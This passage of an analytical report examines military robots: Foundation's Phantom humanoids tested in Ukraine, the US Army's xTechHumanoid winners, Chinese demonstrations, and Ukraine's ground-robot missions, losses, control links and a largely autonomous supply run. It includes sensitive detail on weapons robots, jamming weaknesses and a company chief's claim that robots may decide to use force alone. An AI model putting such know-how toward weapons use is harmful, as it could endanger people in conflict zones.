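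The 25% completion rate comes from a small sample on one wet Sunday, and these robots will improve. Still, conditions were much easier than in a police siege, because the firefighters who lit the fire wanted the robot to succeed. In Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026), Michael Milford, a robotics professor in Queensland, called the robots at the Games "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events". That seems right for the sprint, though the fire station was less contrived than most laboratory tests.

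### Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine

Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026. It calls this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. Bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, citing TIME, says the robots were meant to support frontline reconnaissance. The company also told TIME that Phantom could handle pistols, shotguns and M-16-type rifles.

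The two Phantom MK-1 robots tested in Ukraine mostly did supply tasks in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report. They could carry about 20 kg, but they were not waterproof and their batteries did not last long enough for wide use. Each costs about $150,000. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either robot fired a weapon or met an enemy soldier.

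The favourable part of the account comes from the company, whose chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the tests proved that the robots could collect supplies in places where soldiers now risk their lives. He did not say how many trips they made, how far they walked or how often they fell. Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and that the Pentagon gave no comment. The admitted weaknesses are more believable than the successes, because a company selling robots has no reason to invent faults.

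There are also reasons to be cautious about Foundation. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reports that Pathak previously ran Synapse, a financial technology firm that went bankrupt in 2024, and that General Motors rejected Foundation's suggestion that the two companies had close ties. Foundation has $24 million in research contracts from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight" because Eric Trump, the president's son, advises the company. Foundation replied that he had already been an investor. The contracts pay for feasibility tests and do not show that any service has accepted the robot.

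Phantom 2, or MK2, was supposed to fix the problems. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2*, Foundation unveiled the robot in late 2026 with stronger motors and protection against rain and dust. Field tests had shown that a robot needs stronger joints, a longer running time and the ability to get up by itself after a fall, which suggests the MK-1 had trouble with all three.

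| Subject | What Foundation said earlier in 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of Phantom 2 | April 2026 | Unveiled months later |
| Payload of Phantom 2 | First about 80 kg, later twice the MK-1's (about 40 kg) | 91 kg, still the maker's claim |
| Use in Ukraine | Phantom 2 to go there in 2026 | Company says its defence work focuses on logistics |
| Production | Thousands a year, starting in 2026 | Early production planned for early 2027 |
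| Cost | Under $20,000 each if it makes 500,000 | Says it has halved the cost of parts |

A 91 kg payload would be remarkable for Phantom 2, because its predecessor, the MK-1, weighs 80 kg. If Phantom 2 has a similar mass, a full load would more than double the weight on its legs and raise the heat in its leg motors to about four and a half times the unloaded level. It might well lift 91 kg, but for a supply robot, the distance it could carry that load is a more useful measure.

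A lack of money may hold Phantom back before engineering problems do. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reports that Foundation ran short of cash at the end of October 2026 and paid staff late. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), citing Euronews, says Phantom could be using weapons from 2027. The company says a person would make the final decision to use force, but Pathak has said that some time-critical situations would require the robot to decide alone.

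### What the US Army chose

The US Army ran xTechHumanoid, a prize contest for technology that might make humanoid robots useful to soldiers. It received 103 proposals and picked ten finalists, according to LB.ua. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. The five winners were announced on 29 September, according to *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026).

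| Winner | Technology |
|---|---|
| ACES Group | Energy storage that scales from a single robot to a large base |
| Hydroplane | Light, compact mobile power generator |
| IHMC Robotics | Alex, a humanoid with impact-resistant joints and ballistic protection |
| Ras Labs | Touch sensors for fingertips |
| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns a commander's intent into actions for robots |

Only one of the five is a complete robot, and two are power supplies. The judges' choices suggest that the Army sees energy as a main obstacle, which is consistent with the battery arithmetic. The joint-service group that ran the contest with the Army is still working on power. Hydroplane's generator is meant for places where an enemy threatens the supply line, and any robot waiting behind a cordon for fresh batteries is in that situation.

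Alex is the humanoid from Calvert's more recent door tests. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) explains that it has 29 joints with "quasi-direct drive" motors that are highly backdrivable, meaning that a push on the limb can turn the motor. This matters when a robot falls. Many robot joints use a small, fast motor with a high gear ratio, and a sudden blow to the limb then has to spin the motor up through the gears. The resistance the limb feels follows a simple rule:

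inertia felt at the joint = inertia of the motor's rotor × (gear ratio)²

With the same rotor, a joint with a gear ratio of 100 to 1 resists a blow with a hundred times the inertia of one with a ratio of 10 to 1, and the gear teeth take the force. A low ratio lets the limb give way, as a person's arm does. But the gears then multiply the motor's torque less, so the motor must produce more torque to hold the same load, which means a bigger motor or more heat.

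"Ballistic protection" could mean light panels that stop only pistol rounds or much heavier plates that stop rifle fire. Alex relies on what the Army calls hybrid autonomy, in which AI and a human operator share control. Winning two days of demonstrations shows that the judges thought the technology promising, but not that Alex could fall down a staircase under fire and keep working.

### China's military humanoids

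Two days after the August Games ended, the newspaper of China's armed forces urged researchers to move robot technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. Reuters reported this in September 2026 in a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic papers, patents and other documents. The review is the best public source on the subject, and it found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

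Reuters found steadily growing interest in humanoids from the Chinese military. The military issued a tender for one humanoid in May 2025, and four months later a notice linked to the National University of Defense Technology sought a system for robot perception and hand work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled these two tenders. In June 2026 the military budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect training data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they could cross. The sums are small and pay for the sort of research that civilian laboratories also do. An army about to send humanoids into battle would presumably buy them in larger numbers. University researchers have also modelled robots clearing a building alongside troops, but only in calculations.

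China's public demonstrations look more warlike. In November 2025, cadets from China and 13 other countries watched a robot at an army engineering university in Nanjing copy the punches and blocks of a soldier in a sensor suit, while its software kept it balanced. Chip.pl's *Chiny zrobiły swojego Terminatora. Pierwszy taki żołnierz-robot zadaje arcyważne pytanie* (2025) rightly calls this closer to advanced remote control than to an autonomous soldier. It adds that the demonstration gave no information about the robot's price, armour, power source, running time or resistance to jamming, and that there were no independent tests in bad weather, in cramped buildings or under fire.

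The most elaborate demonstration so far comes from Norinco, a state-owned arms company. Chinese state television's military channel broadcast it on 3 December 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), or a day earlier, according to Antena 3's *China a prezentat soldatul robot umanoid*. A humanoid in a helmet, camouflage and load-carrying vest ducks under obstacles, crawls, places a dummy demolition charge and withdraws. It then signals to three four-legged robots, which Chinese television calls robot wolves, that the way ahead is clear. The humanoid is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs 65 kg, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*.

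In another part of the film, a reporter wears a motion-capture suit and a second humanoid copies her in real time. Norinco's spokesman says the robot can also patrol by itself, but nobody independent has verified this. The reporter tells viewers that the robot's "brain" is not yet developed enough. The film shows a robot body that can crawl and grip while a person makes at least some of the decisions.

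The humanoid's hand signal to the wolves is probably for the audience, since a communications unit already links it to the other robots. CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата* (2026) says the link runs over optical fibre or 5G. An enemy can't jam a fibre with radio noise, but a robot crawling under barbed wire has to drag the fibre without snagging it. A 5G link lets the robot move freely but needs a working network nearby.

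The quadrupeds are further along in military trials than the humanoid. They took part in an exercise with a Chinese army group in July 2025, whereas the humanoid has appeared on a test ground and was due at an air show. CNews also reports that China will require export licences for some advanced walking robots from 29 December 2026, because they could be used for reconnaissance and work with explosives. Most of the world's humanoids come from China, so the licences may make it harder for other armies to build a force of them.

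### Does a robot soldier need a human shape?

Buildings are designed for people, so a human shape may help a robot fight inside them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that humanoids could have an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in urban combat, which involves stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that two hands and two feet could in theory combine mobility, climbing and manipulation. Foundation argues that a robot with hands can use weapons an army already owns, so it doesn't need a specially designed gun.

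A robot doesn't need a human shape to handle doors and stairs. The laboratory tests showed that a quadruped with an arm can get through doors too, and quadrupeds climb stairs with less risk of falling than a humanoid. In results published in 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich had a quadruped with hooked feet climb a ladder. The human shape does help with tools, vehicles and weapons made for human hands. But an army can fit a remote-control kit to a truck more easily than it can teach a robot to drive one, and a rifle in flexible arms is less steady than a gun on a motorised mount.

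| Requirement | Humanoid | Quadruped with an arm | Wheels or tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Yes, with a risk of falling | Yes | Some tracked machines |
| Doors with handles | Yes, slowly | Yes | With an arm |
| Ladders | Possible, but few have shown it | Shown with special feet | No |
| Human tools and vehicles | Its best case | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Standing guard for days | Needs power to stay upright | Can lie down and rest | Can park |
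| Staying upright after damage to one limb | Unlikely for a leg | Sometimes | Usually |

Non-humanoid robots also have an advantage in cost. Phantom MK-1 costs twice as much as Spot at its lowest reported price, though accessories can make Spot the more expensive of the two. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that making robots look human is complex and expensive, and that Ukraine's experience supports using machines that a country can adapt and manufacture quickly and cheaply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do. Phantom was used for supply in Ukraine, but Chou herself thinks four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple supply and reconnaissance.

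Humanoids cannot yet do many different jobs reliably, whereas wheeled machines already work. If humanoids could, supporters would have a good argument that they are getting cheaper and that one might replace several specialised machines. An army also needs an all-purpose machine less than a household does, because it can send a tracked carrier up the road, a drone through the window and a quadruped up the stairs. A humanoid is most useful where a single machine has to do all of this alone, for example inside a ship or a bunker.

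Amir (2026) reports in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that Ukraine may have approved work on combat humanoids. However, Amir expects lower costs to favour simpler wheeled machines, which Ukraine already uses in large numbers.

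## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

Amir expects wheeled and tracked robots to beat humanoids on cost, and such machines already work under fire in Ukraine every day. No other war has produced as large a record of ground robots facing people who are trying to destroy them. Most of that record comes from Ukraine's government, army units and manufacturers, who all want money, equipment or foreign support, and much of the rest comes from Russian military bloggers. Outside journalists and analysts rely largely on video and interviews from one side or the other.

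### How many missions, and who counts them

Ukrainian forces completed 31,398 missions with uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The table shows the ministry's monthly counts of these missions and of Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drones hit. The mission counts come from 24tv.ua's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК*, and the counts of robots hit come from the news site Fraza (2026).

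| Month of 2026 | Ukrainian robot missions | Russian ground robots reported hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,663 | 370 |
| July | 19,935 | 456 |
| August | 25,136 | 511 |
| September | 28,491 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |
| Total | 171,253 | 3,815 |

Most of these missions are deliveries. Supply and evacuation make up about 95% of tasks in the units that use robots most, according to Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026), which draws on a study by the Kyiv researcher Lesia Bidochko. If the rest of the army has a similar mix, about 1,600 of October's missions were for other purposes, such as laying mines, scouting or fighting. Few of the missions are evacuations. Robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations,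 according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

Flying drones created the demand for robot deliveries. Each side can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front, so a supply truck is unlikely to last long there. A ground robot is smaller, lower and cheaper than a truck, and its driver controls it remotely. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that one brigade's robots carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kg) per trip and do 80% of its supply work. A colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the same brigade's share at 70%. Both figures are probably rough estimates by the unit.

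Ukrainian units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and earn "e-points" for each one that is confirmed. They can spend the points on drones, jamming equipment or more ground robots in an online military shop called Brave1 Market. Units that don't log their missions find it harder to replace lost robots, so Ukraine has unusually good records of what its robots deliver. But units have a reason to log every short trip and much less reason to log a robot that never arrived, so the monthly counts can't show what share of missions fail.

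Changes in how missions are recorded probably explain some of the growth too. The Debrief's *Ukraine Says It Captured a Russian Position Using Only Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives 2,900 missions for November 2025, and a rise to 7,511 within two winter months is very steep. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) reports that the number of units using robots rose from 117 to 230 in the first half of 2026. Each unit averaged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the early growth came from more units using robots rather than from each unit running more missions.

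Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Rivero. Ukraine planned to contract for 50,000 in 2026, but by mid-May one official marketplace had delivered only about 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 robots that units had ordered through it. Units also buy directly from makers, so the true total is higher. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* gives a typical price of $10,000 to $30,000 per robot. Phantom MK-1, the humanoid that Foundation tested in Ukraine, costs five times the top of that range.

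### The assault of December 2024

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with drones and ground robots instead of infantry. A brigade spokesperson announced the attack on television on 20 December, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* relied on the same spokesperson, who did not give the date of the attack or say which positions the machines had destroyed.

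The fullest account is The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with officers who took part. Their commander asked whether they could organise a drone-only assault within a week. They mapped routes and checkpoints, rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. The force of about 30 drones included ground robots with machine guns, ground robots that blew themselves up, FPV drones and large copters that dropped bombs. Other drones watched from above. The attack took one or two hours.

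Each machine had its own pilot, and the operation involved just under 100people, including planners and support staff, or about three people per machine. The attack kept infantry out of the first wave, but it took more people than an infantry platoon, which has about 30 to 40 soldiers.

Khartiia says it learned from intercepted radio messages that Russian troops panicked. A Khartiia sergeant says in *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, that Russian fire destroyed none of the drones. Mud was more of a problem. One ground robot got stuck, and another, with a gun turret, bogged down on the way back.

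404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* relays a Wall Street Journal account of Ukrainian footage that seems to show the same attack. The Journal reported 50 aerial drones, perhaps because it included those that only watched. In the footage, a Russian FPV drone came close to destroying a ground robot. Surprise also helped the attackers, and they would have less of it a second time.

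As soon as the robots had finished, soldiers moved in and took the position, which Ukraine still held two months later. The soldiers found Russian bodies there, a Khartiia spokesperson told the Journal. So the robots won the first encounter before infantry captured the position. The Debrief quotes Major General Curtis Taylor of the US Army as noting that soldiers had to move in "very quickly" to hold it.

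### The surrender of July 2025

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying explosives blew up the entrance to a Russian dugout. A second robot was approaching when the two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. A small drone then led them to the Ukrainian lines, where they lay down on the ground.

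Earlier Ukrainian infantry assaults on the area had failed. This time the infantry waited until the Russians had surrendered, then occupied the tree line within 15 minutes. The brigade's video shows the explosion and the sign, which makes this one of the better documented cases, though the brigade chose and narrated the footage.

The two soldiers faced a second explosion and could not fight back, because the robot's operator was out of reach. The robot could not have searched the dugout or handcuffed anyone, but it still took the position because it could destroy the shelter and the soldiers knew another robot was coming. Police can usually avoid this situation by withdrawing to the edge of a cordon and waiting.

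### One robot at an intersection for 45 days

Later that year the brigade's parent formation, the 3rd Army Corps, reported that a single ground robot had defended a position for 45 days. A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that the robot, a Droid TW 12.7 with a machine gun, guarded a key intersection under constant attack. Washington Technology dates the operation to the summer, while Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, dates it to late 2025.

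The robot's operator sat about 10 km away. Drones monitored the approaches for movement, and the operator fired the gun once someone had confirmed a threat. The spokesperson says that this "disrupted every attempted breakthrough" and that no Ukrainian died. The corps' summary doesn't give the number or size of the attacks, so it's unclear how hard a test this was.

Mykola Zinkevych, an officer of the corps, said that only the robot was present at the position. But according to Kirichenko, it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. Each time, either people went to the robot or it drove back to them, and if it left, something else presumably covered the intersection. Rivero, apparently describing the same operation, writes that the robot shielded Ukrainian infantry, so soldiers were probably not far behind it.

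The 45-day defence is the best available evidence that a robot can hold a position, but the robot had a supply line. Corps officials told Washington Technology that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. They fit larger batteries or give each robot two to four batteries. The robot could not have lasted 45 days if the Russians had cut it off from its mechanics, as a police cordon would.

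DevDroid, which makes the Droid, reports a shorter fight involving a lighter model. Konyk's *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* relays the company's claim that the robot destroyed two drones waiting in ambush by a road, shot two Russian soldiers, survived shelling and then drove back another group. The video shows the robot in action, but DevDroid sells armed robots and has an interest in how the fight is described.

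### The April 2026 claim and the other firsts

President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 13 April 2026 that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said that the Russians had surrendered and that Ukraine had used no infantry and suffered no losses. *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), published by The Moscow Times, notes that he gave no location and cites experts who considered the statement mainly a public-relations move. One of them, the Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak, thought the position was probably small and secondary but still saw its capture as a sign of a significant shift.

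The Debrief points out that nobody had fully verified the claim independently, and that it was unclear what "captured" meant or whether earlier attacks had weakened the position. It is unclear which operation Zelensky meant. His description closely fits the July 2025 surrender, except that infantry entered that position afterwards. 404 Media suggests he meant the Khartiia assault instead, but the Journal's account of that attack doesn't mention a surrender.

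| Date | Event | Claimed as the first | Who makes the claim | What soldiers did on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Attack near Lyptsi | Ground attack using only robotic systems | Khartiia Brigade | Occupied the position afterwards |
| July 2025 | Surrender in the Kharkiv region | Confirmed successful assault by unmanned machines only, with prisoners | 3rd Assault Brigade | Entered after the surrender |
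| Second half of 2025 | 45-day defence | Fully robotic defence of a position in Ukraine | 3rd Army Corps | Probably serviced the robot |
| January 2026 | Surrender of three Russians near Lyman | Surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle | Lowy Institute ("likely") | Not described |
| April 2026, date of announcement | Capture of a position, place not given | Position taken only by unmanned machines | Zelensky | Nothing, he says |

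Khartiia has the best claim to the first assault by unmanned platforms alone. The 3rd Assault Brigade called its July operation "the first confirmed successful assault" of this kind, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, but Khartiia's attack came seven months earlier. The 3rd Assault Brigade does seem to have the first reported surrender in which ground robots took part. The January 2026 case can be the first only if the July one doesn't count, perhaps because flying drones also took part. Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022.

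The last column of the table matters more than these disputes. In the two assaults with detailed accounts, soldiers entered the position soon after the machines had finished. Zelensky's claim is the only one that involves no soldiers, and it is also the vaguest.

### Losses and failed missions

The defence ministry says that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026, or about 12 a day. According to Fraza, drone crews film each hit, and specialists at Brave1, the state-backed technology group behind the online shop, check the video. This is better than taking a unit's word for it, but Ukraine is still checking its own claims.

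Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally is lower, at 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. The ministry's count of 4,073 is higher even though it covers less than one year and the General Staff's covers nearly five, so the two must measure different things. The ministry includes disabled machines, and crews may hit the same robot more than once or hit one that the Russians later repair. The 4,073 figure is therefore safer to read as the number of successful strikes than as the number of robots permanently lost.

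Neither tally can be converted into a loss rate without the number of Russian robots or missions. The ministry argues that the losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs instead. This is plausible, since the supplies still have to reach the front, but the ministry is assessing its own success.

Ukraine doesn't publish a matching count of its own losses. Rivero says Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian ground robots that are lost. A platoon commander told AP that the cost is considerable when three or four robots are destroyed in a week, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. The article adds that the robots are easy targets because they move slowly and mostly over open ground.

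A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that, in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain stop robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. This figure describes bad stretches of the front, not the average. It is not a loss rate either, since a robot stuck in a ditch has failed but may not be lost. Still, a count of successful missions can leave out many failures. At that rate, 1,000 deliveries on the ministry's list would have taken 5,000 attempts.

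Neither army appears to publish how many missions a robot survives on average. The closest figure comes from a Ukrainian soldier, also quoted by the Lowy Institute, whose unit sent one Termit, a Ukrainian-made carrier robot, on 18 trips in a month. It was moving for 88.5 hours in total, just under five hours per trip. If the risk of losing a robot is the same on every trip, the average number of trips it starts, including the one on which it is lost, is one divided by that risk.

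| Risk of loss per trip | Average trips, including the last | Chance of surviving 18 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 70% |
| 5% | 20 | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 15% |
| 20% | 5 | 2% |

The Termit's month suggests a risk of perhaps 5% or less on its route, but soldiers are more likely to tell a journalist about a robot that lasted than about one that a drone hit on its second trip. A cruder calculation divides all 171,253 missions logged by October among the 15,000 robots delivered in 2025, which gives about 11 missions each. The true average is lower because robots delivered in 2026 did some of that work, though many of the robots are still running and will complete more missions.

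The largest reported failure took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, on about 28 October 2026. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to pro-Russian channels, which say the 3rd Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. They say Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV drones and bomb-dropping drones stopped the attack. Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that analyses war footage, cited pro-Russian sources for the loss of all 28.

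As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. Defence24 also notes that it was unclear exactly where it took place and whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part. Russian bloggers have as much reason to report heavy robot losses as Ukrainian brigades have to report successes. Still, 24tv.ua repeats the number 28 as fact, which suggests that at least some Ukrainian media believe the attack happened.

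If the Russian account is right, drones that cost hundreds of dollars each stopped 28 robots worth perhaps $280,000 to $840,000, and Russian soldiers may never have had to fire a rifle. Surprise had helped Khartiia two years earlier, but by late 2026 Russian crews knew what an armed ground robot looked like. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) accepts that the Russian drones won but expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack could succeed. It could, but more robots alone won't help much if each group faces the same drone defences.

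Robots have done better as part of a larger force. Earlier that autumn, the 3rd Army Corps used them in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the same area. The corps says that robots fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications, that heavy drones carried some of the robots behind Russian lines, and that jammers kept Russian drones away during the advance. The corps commander, Andriy Biletskyi, says the operation recovered 277 square kilometres. This is the closest the Ukrainian record comes to robots winning a battle, but there is no way to separate their contribution from that of the soldiers, drones and jammers.

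### How the operator stays in contact

People steer nearly all these robots by remote control. Rivero lists four ways to carry the signal: radio, satellite, fibre-optic cable and relay aircraft. Each has weaknesses, and crews often carry equipment for more than one.

| Link | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Simple and cheap | Jamming, hills, buildings, bad weather, interference from friendly equipment |
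| Satellite, usually Starlink | Works far beyond the horizon | Outages, slow data and poor video |
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio noise can't jam it | Blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it, and its length limits the robot's range |
| Relay aircraft | Gets a radio signal over obstacles | The aircraft can be shot down, jammed or run out of power |

Radio control is least reliable near the enemy. A signal's strength falls with at least the square of distance, so a jammer's noise from 1 km away reaches the robot about 100 times as strong as commands from an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away. A ground robot's antenna also sits low, so any rise between it and the operator can block the signal. Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian robots as well. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the radio controls of some foreign-made models stopped working whenever a friendly drone flew nearby.

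Satellite links avoid much of this, and Euromaidan Press describes Starlink as the army's standard way of driving ground robots remotely. The robots come without terminals, so units fit their own. Rivero says that the connection is sometimes as slow as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. An operator can steer along a road with a blurred picture but may miss a mine or a wire. The Lowy Institute adds that crews still need radio backups and airborne relays.

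Sources disagree about how vulnerable ground robots are to jamming. Kirichenko writes that they are harder to jam than aerial drones. The Khartiia sergeant quoted by UNITED24 Media says jamming affects them much as it does FPV drones, and that further detail is classified. Both could be right, since a ground robot controlled by radio can be jammed like a small drone, but it can more easily carry a satellite terminal.

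Driving is difficult even with a good link. On a bomb-disposal mission in Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero spent nearly 40 minutes moving a robot down a shallow ravine, stopping every few metres to switch between four cameras because none showed what the tracks were about to hit. Losing line of sight was his team's most common cause of failure. Ukrainian crews now often have a drone overhead to show them the ground. This helps, but it adds another machine, another link and usually another pilot. One Ukrainian official told Washington Technology it is a misconception that any drone pilot can sit down and drive a ground robot.

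Training and repair haven't kept up with the number of robots. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that he had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which makes it easier for Russian drones to ambush them. Soldiers estimate that about 200 models are in use, and units have to modify nearly all of them. Spare batteries can be harder to get than a new robot, because buying them requires approval at several levels of the military.

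Some brigades have a workshop of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalion. These workshops can often repair a robot within hours, which keeps far more of the fleet available at any time.

### An autonomous run of nearly 20 km

Software that drives the robot would reduce its dependence on the link. In late October 2026 Khartiia, by then an army corps with its own drone regiment, Lava, reported that a ground robot had driven itself along most of a 20 km supply route near Kharkiv. The robot covered 93% of the route autonomously and the operator took over for 1.4 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

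h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) explains that a second, specialised robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply robot then followed the model and used its cameras to look for the road, its edges and any obstacles, while the AI determined how to steer round them. The operator could still change the route or set the speed for each section.

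By late November, news reports were overstating the robot's autonomy. UA.News reported that it had driven "without operator intervention", and UNIAN called the run the world's first autonomous combat mission, but the regiment's own figures from October include the 1.4 km under human control. An operator could not have driven the robot that distance without a working link. The mission was also a supply run, so the robot didn't have to find or fight anyone.

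Scanning the route beforehand makes the test easier than driving into unknown ground. One robot has to get through before another can do so by itself, and the scan goes out of date. A Khartiia staff officer who planned the December 2024 assault said that a single rainstorm can change conditions dramatically and that maps needed updating almost every day. Scanning also encourages crews to reuse a route, a habit the battalion commander had complained about. An attacker entering a town for the first time would have no scan.

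Even so, the run is an advance. In April, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) described autonomy in these robots as mostly software that pointed out enemy positions. A robot that can keep going for several kilometres without Starlink is harder to stop by jamming. The commander of Lava's ground-robot battalion says that the operator becomes a dispatcher instead of a driver, and that the goal is for one person to supervise several vehicles. That would be a change from the December 2024 assault, which used about three people per machine, but the run involved only one vehicle, so it doesn't show that one person can supervise several.

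Officially, people still decide whether to shoot. DevDroid's robots can detect and track a person automatically, but an official told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. One practical reason, according to the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, is that children and elderly people still live where these robots fight.

### Whether robots replace infantry

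RAND's commentary argues that, for the foreseeable future, ground robots will matter more in support roles than as replacements for infantry. Robots on wheels or tracks can't cross much of the ground that a soldier can climb, jump or wade across. Communication links fail, and autonomous driving needs computing power that either makes the robot more expensive or has to be accessed over the same link. RAND adds that remote control doesn't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, though it keeps the operator alive when the robot is destroyed.

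Kirichenko, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, similarly expects soldiers to remain necessary, based on the fighting in Ukraine. When small groups of Russian soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions and into a town, Ukrainian soldiers have to find them and clear the buildings. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who says robots already allow some people to be moved off the front line but can't yet replace them at scale. Rivero and the Lowy Institute also expect soldiers to be needed.

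Biletskyi, whose corps carried out the 45-day defence and Operation Vivaldi, is more optimistic. He has argued that units making full use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. He has more experience of using robots in combat than almost any other commander. But his corps also needs equipment and recruits, and both are easier to get if people believe that robots can replace many of the soldiers in trenches.

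The two sides disagree partly because RAND is considering how many people the army needs in total, while Biletskyi means infantry in front-line positions. A robot that guards an intersection may take several soldiers out of a trench, but it needs an operator, a drone pilot and workshop support further back. Infantry numbers could fall by 30% without the army shrinking. That would still help Ukraine a great deal, whose General Staff credits ground robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%.

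The first 30% is believable because of supply work. Soldiers who no longer carry ammunition forward are out of danger, even if the robots do no fighting. The ministry eventually wants robots to do all front-line supply. Reaching 80% would be much harder, because robots would also have to do most of the work of searching trenches and buildings, guarding prisoners and holding captured ground. In the assaults with detailed accounts, robots shot at positions or blew them up, and soldiers did the rest.

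## Robots and the police

Police have much less experience with hostile robots than soldiers in Ukraine do. As of late 2026, no police officers are publicly reported to have fought an armed robot that was acting on its own. The closest incidents involved an unarmed delivery robot in Arizona and a small, unarmed humanoid in Macau. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from standoffs in which the police had the robot, commercial robots that alarmed people or got in the way, and sieges of armed people.

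### Standoffs in which the police had the robot

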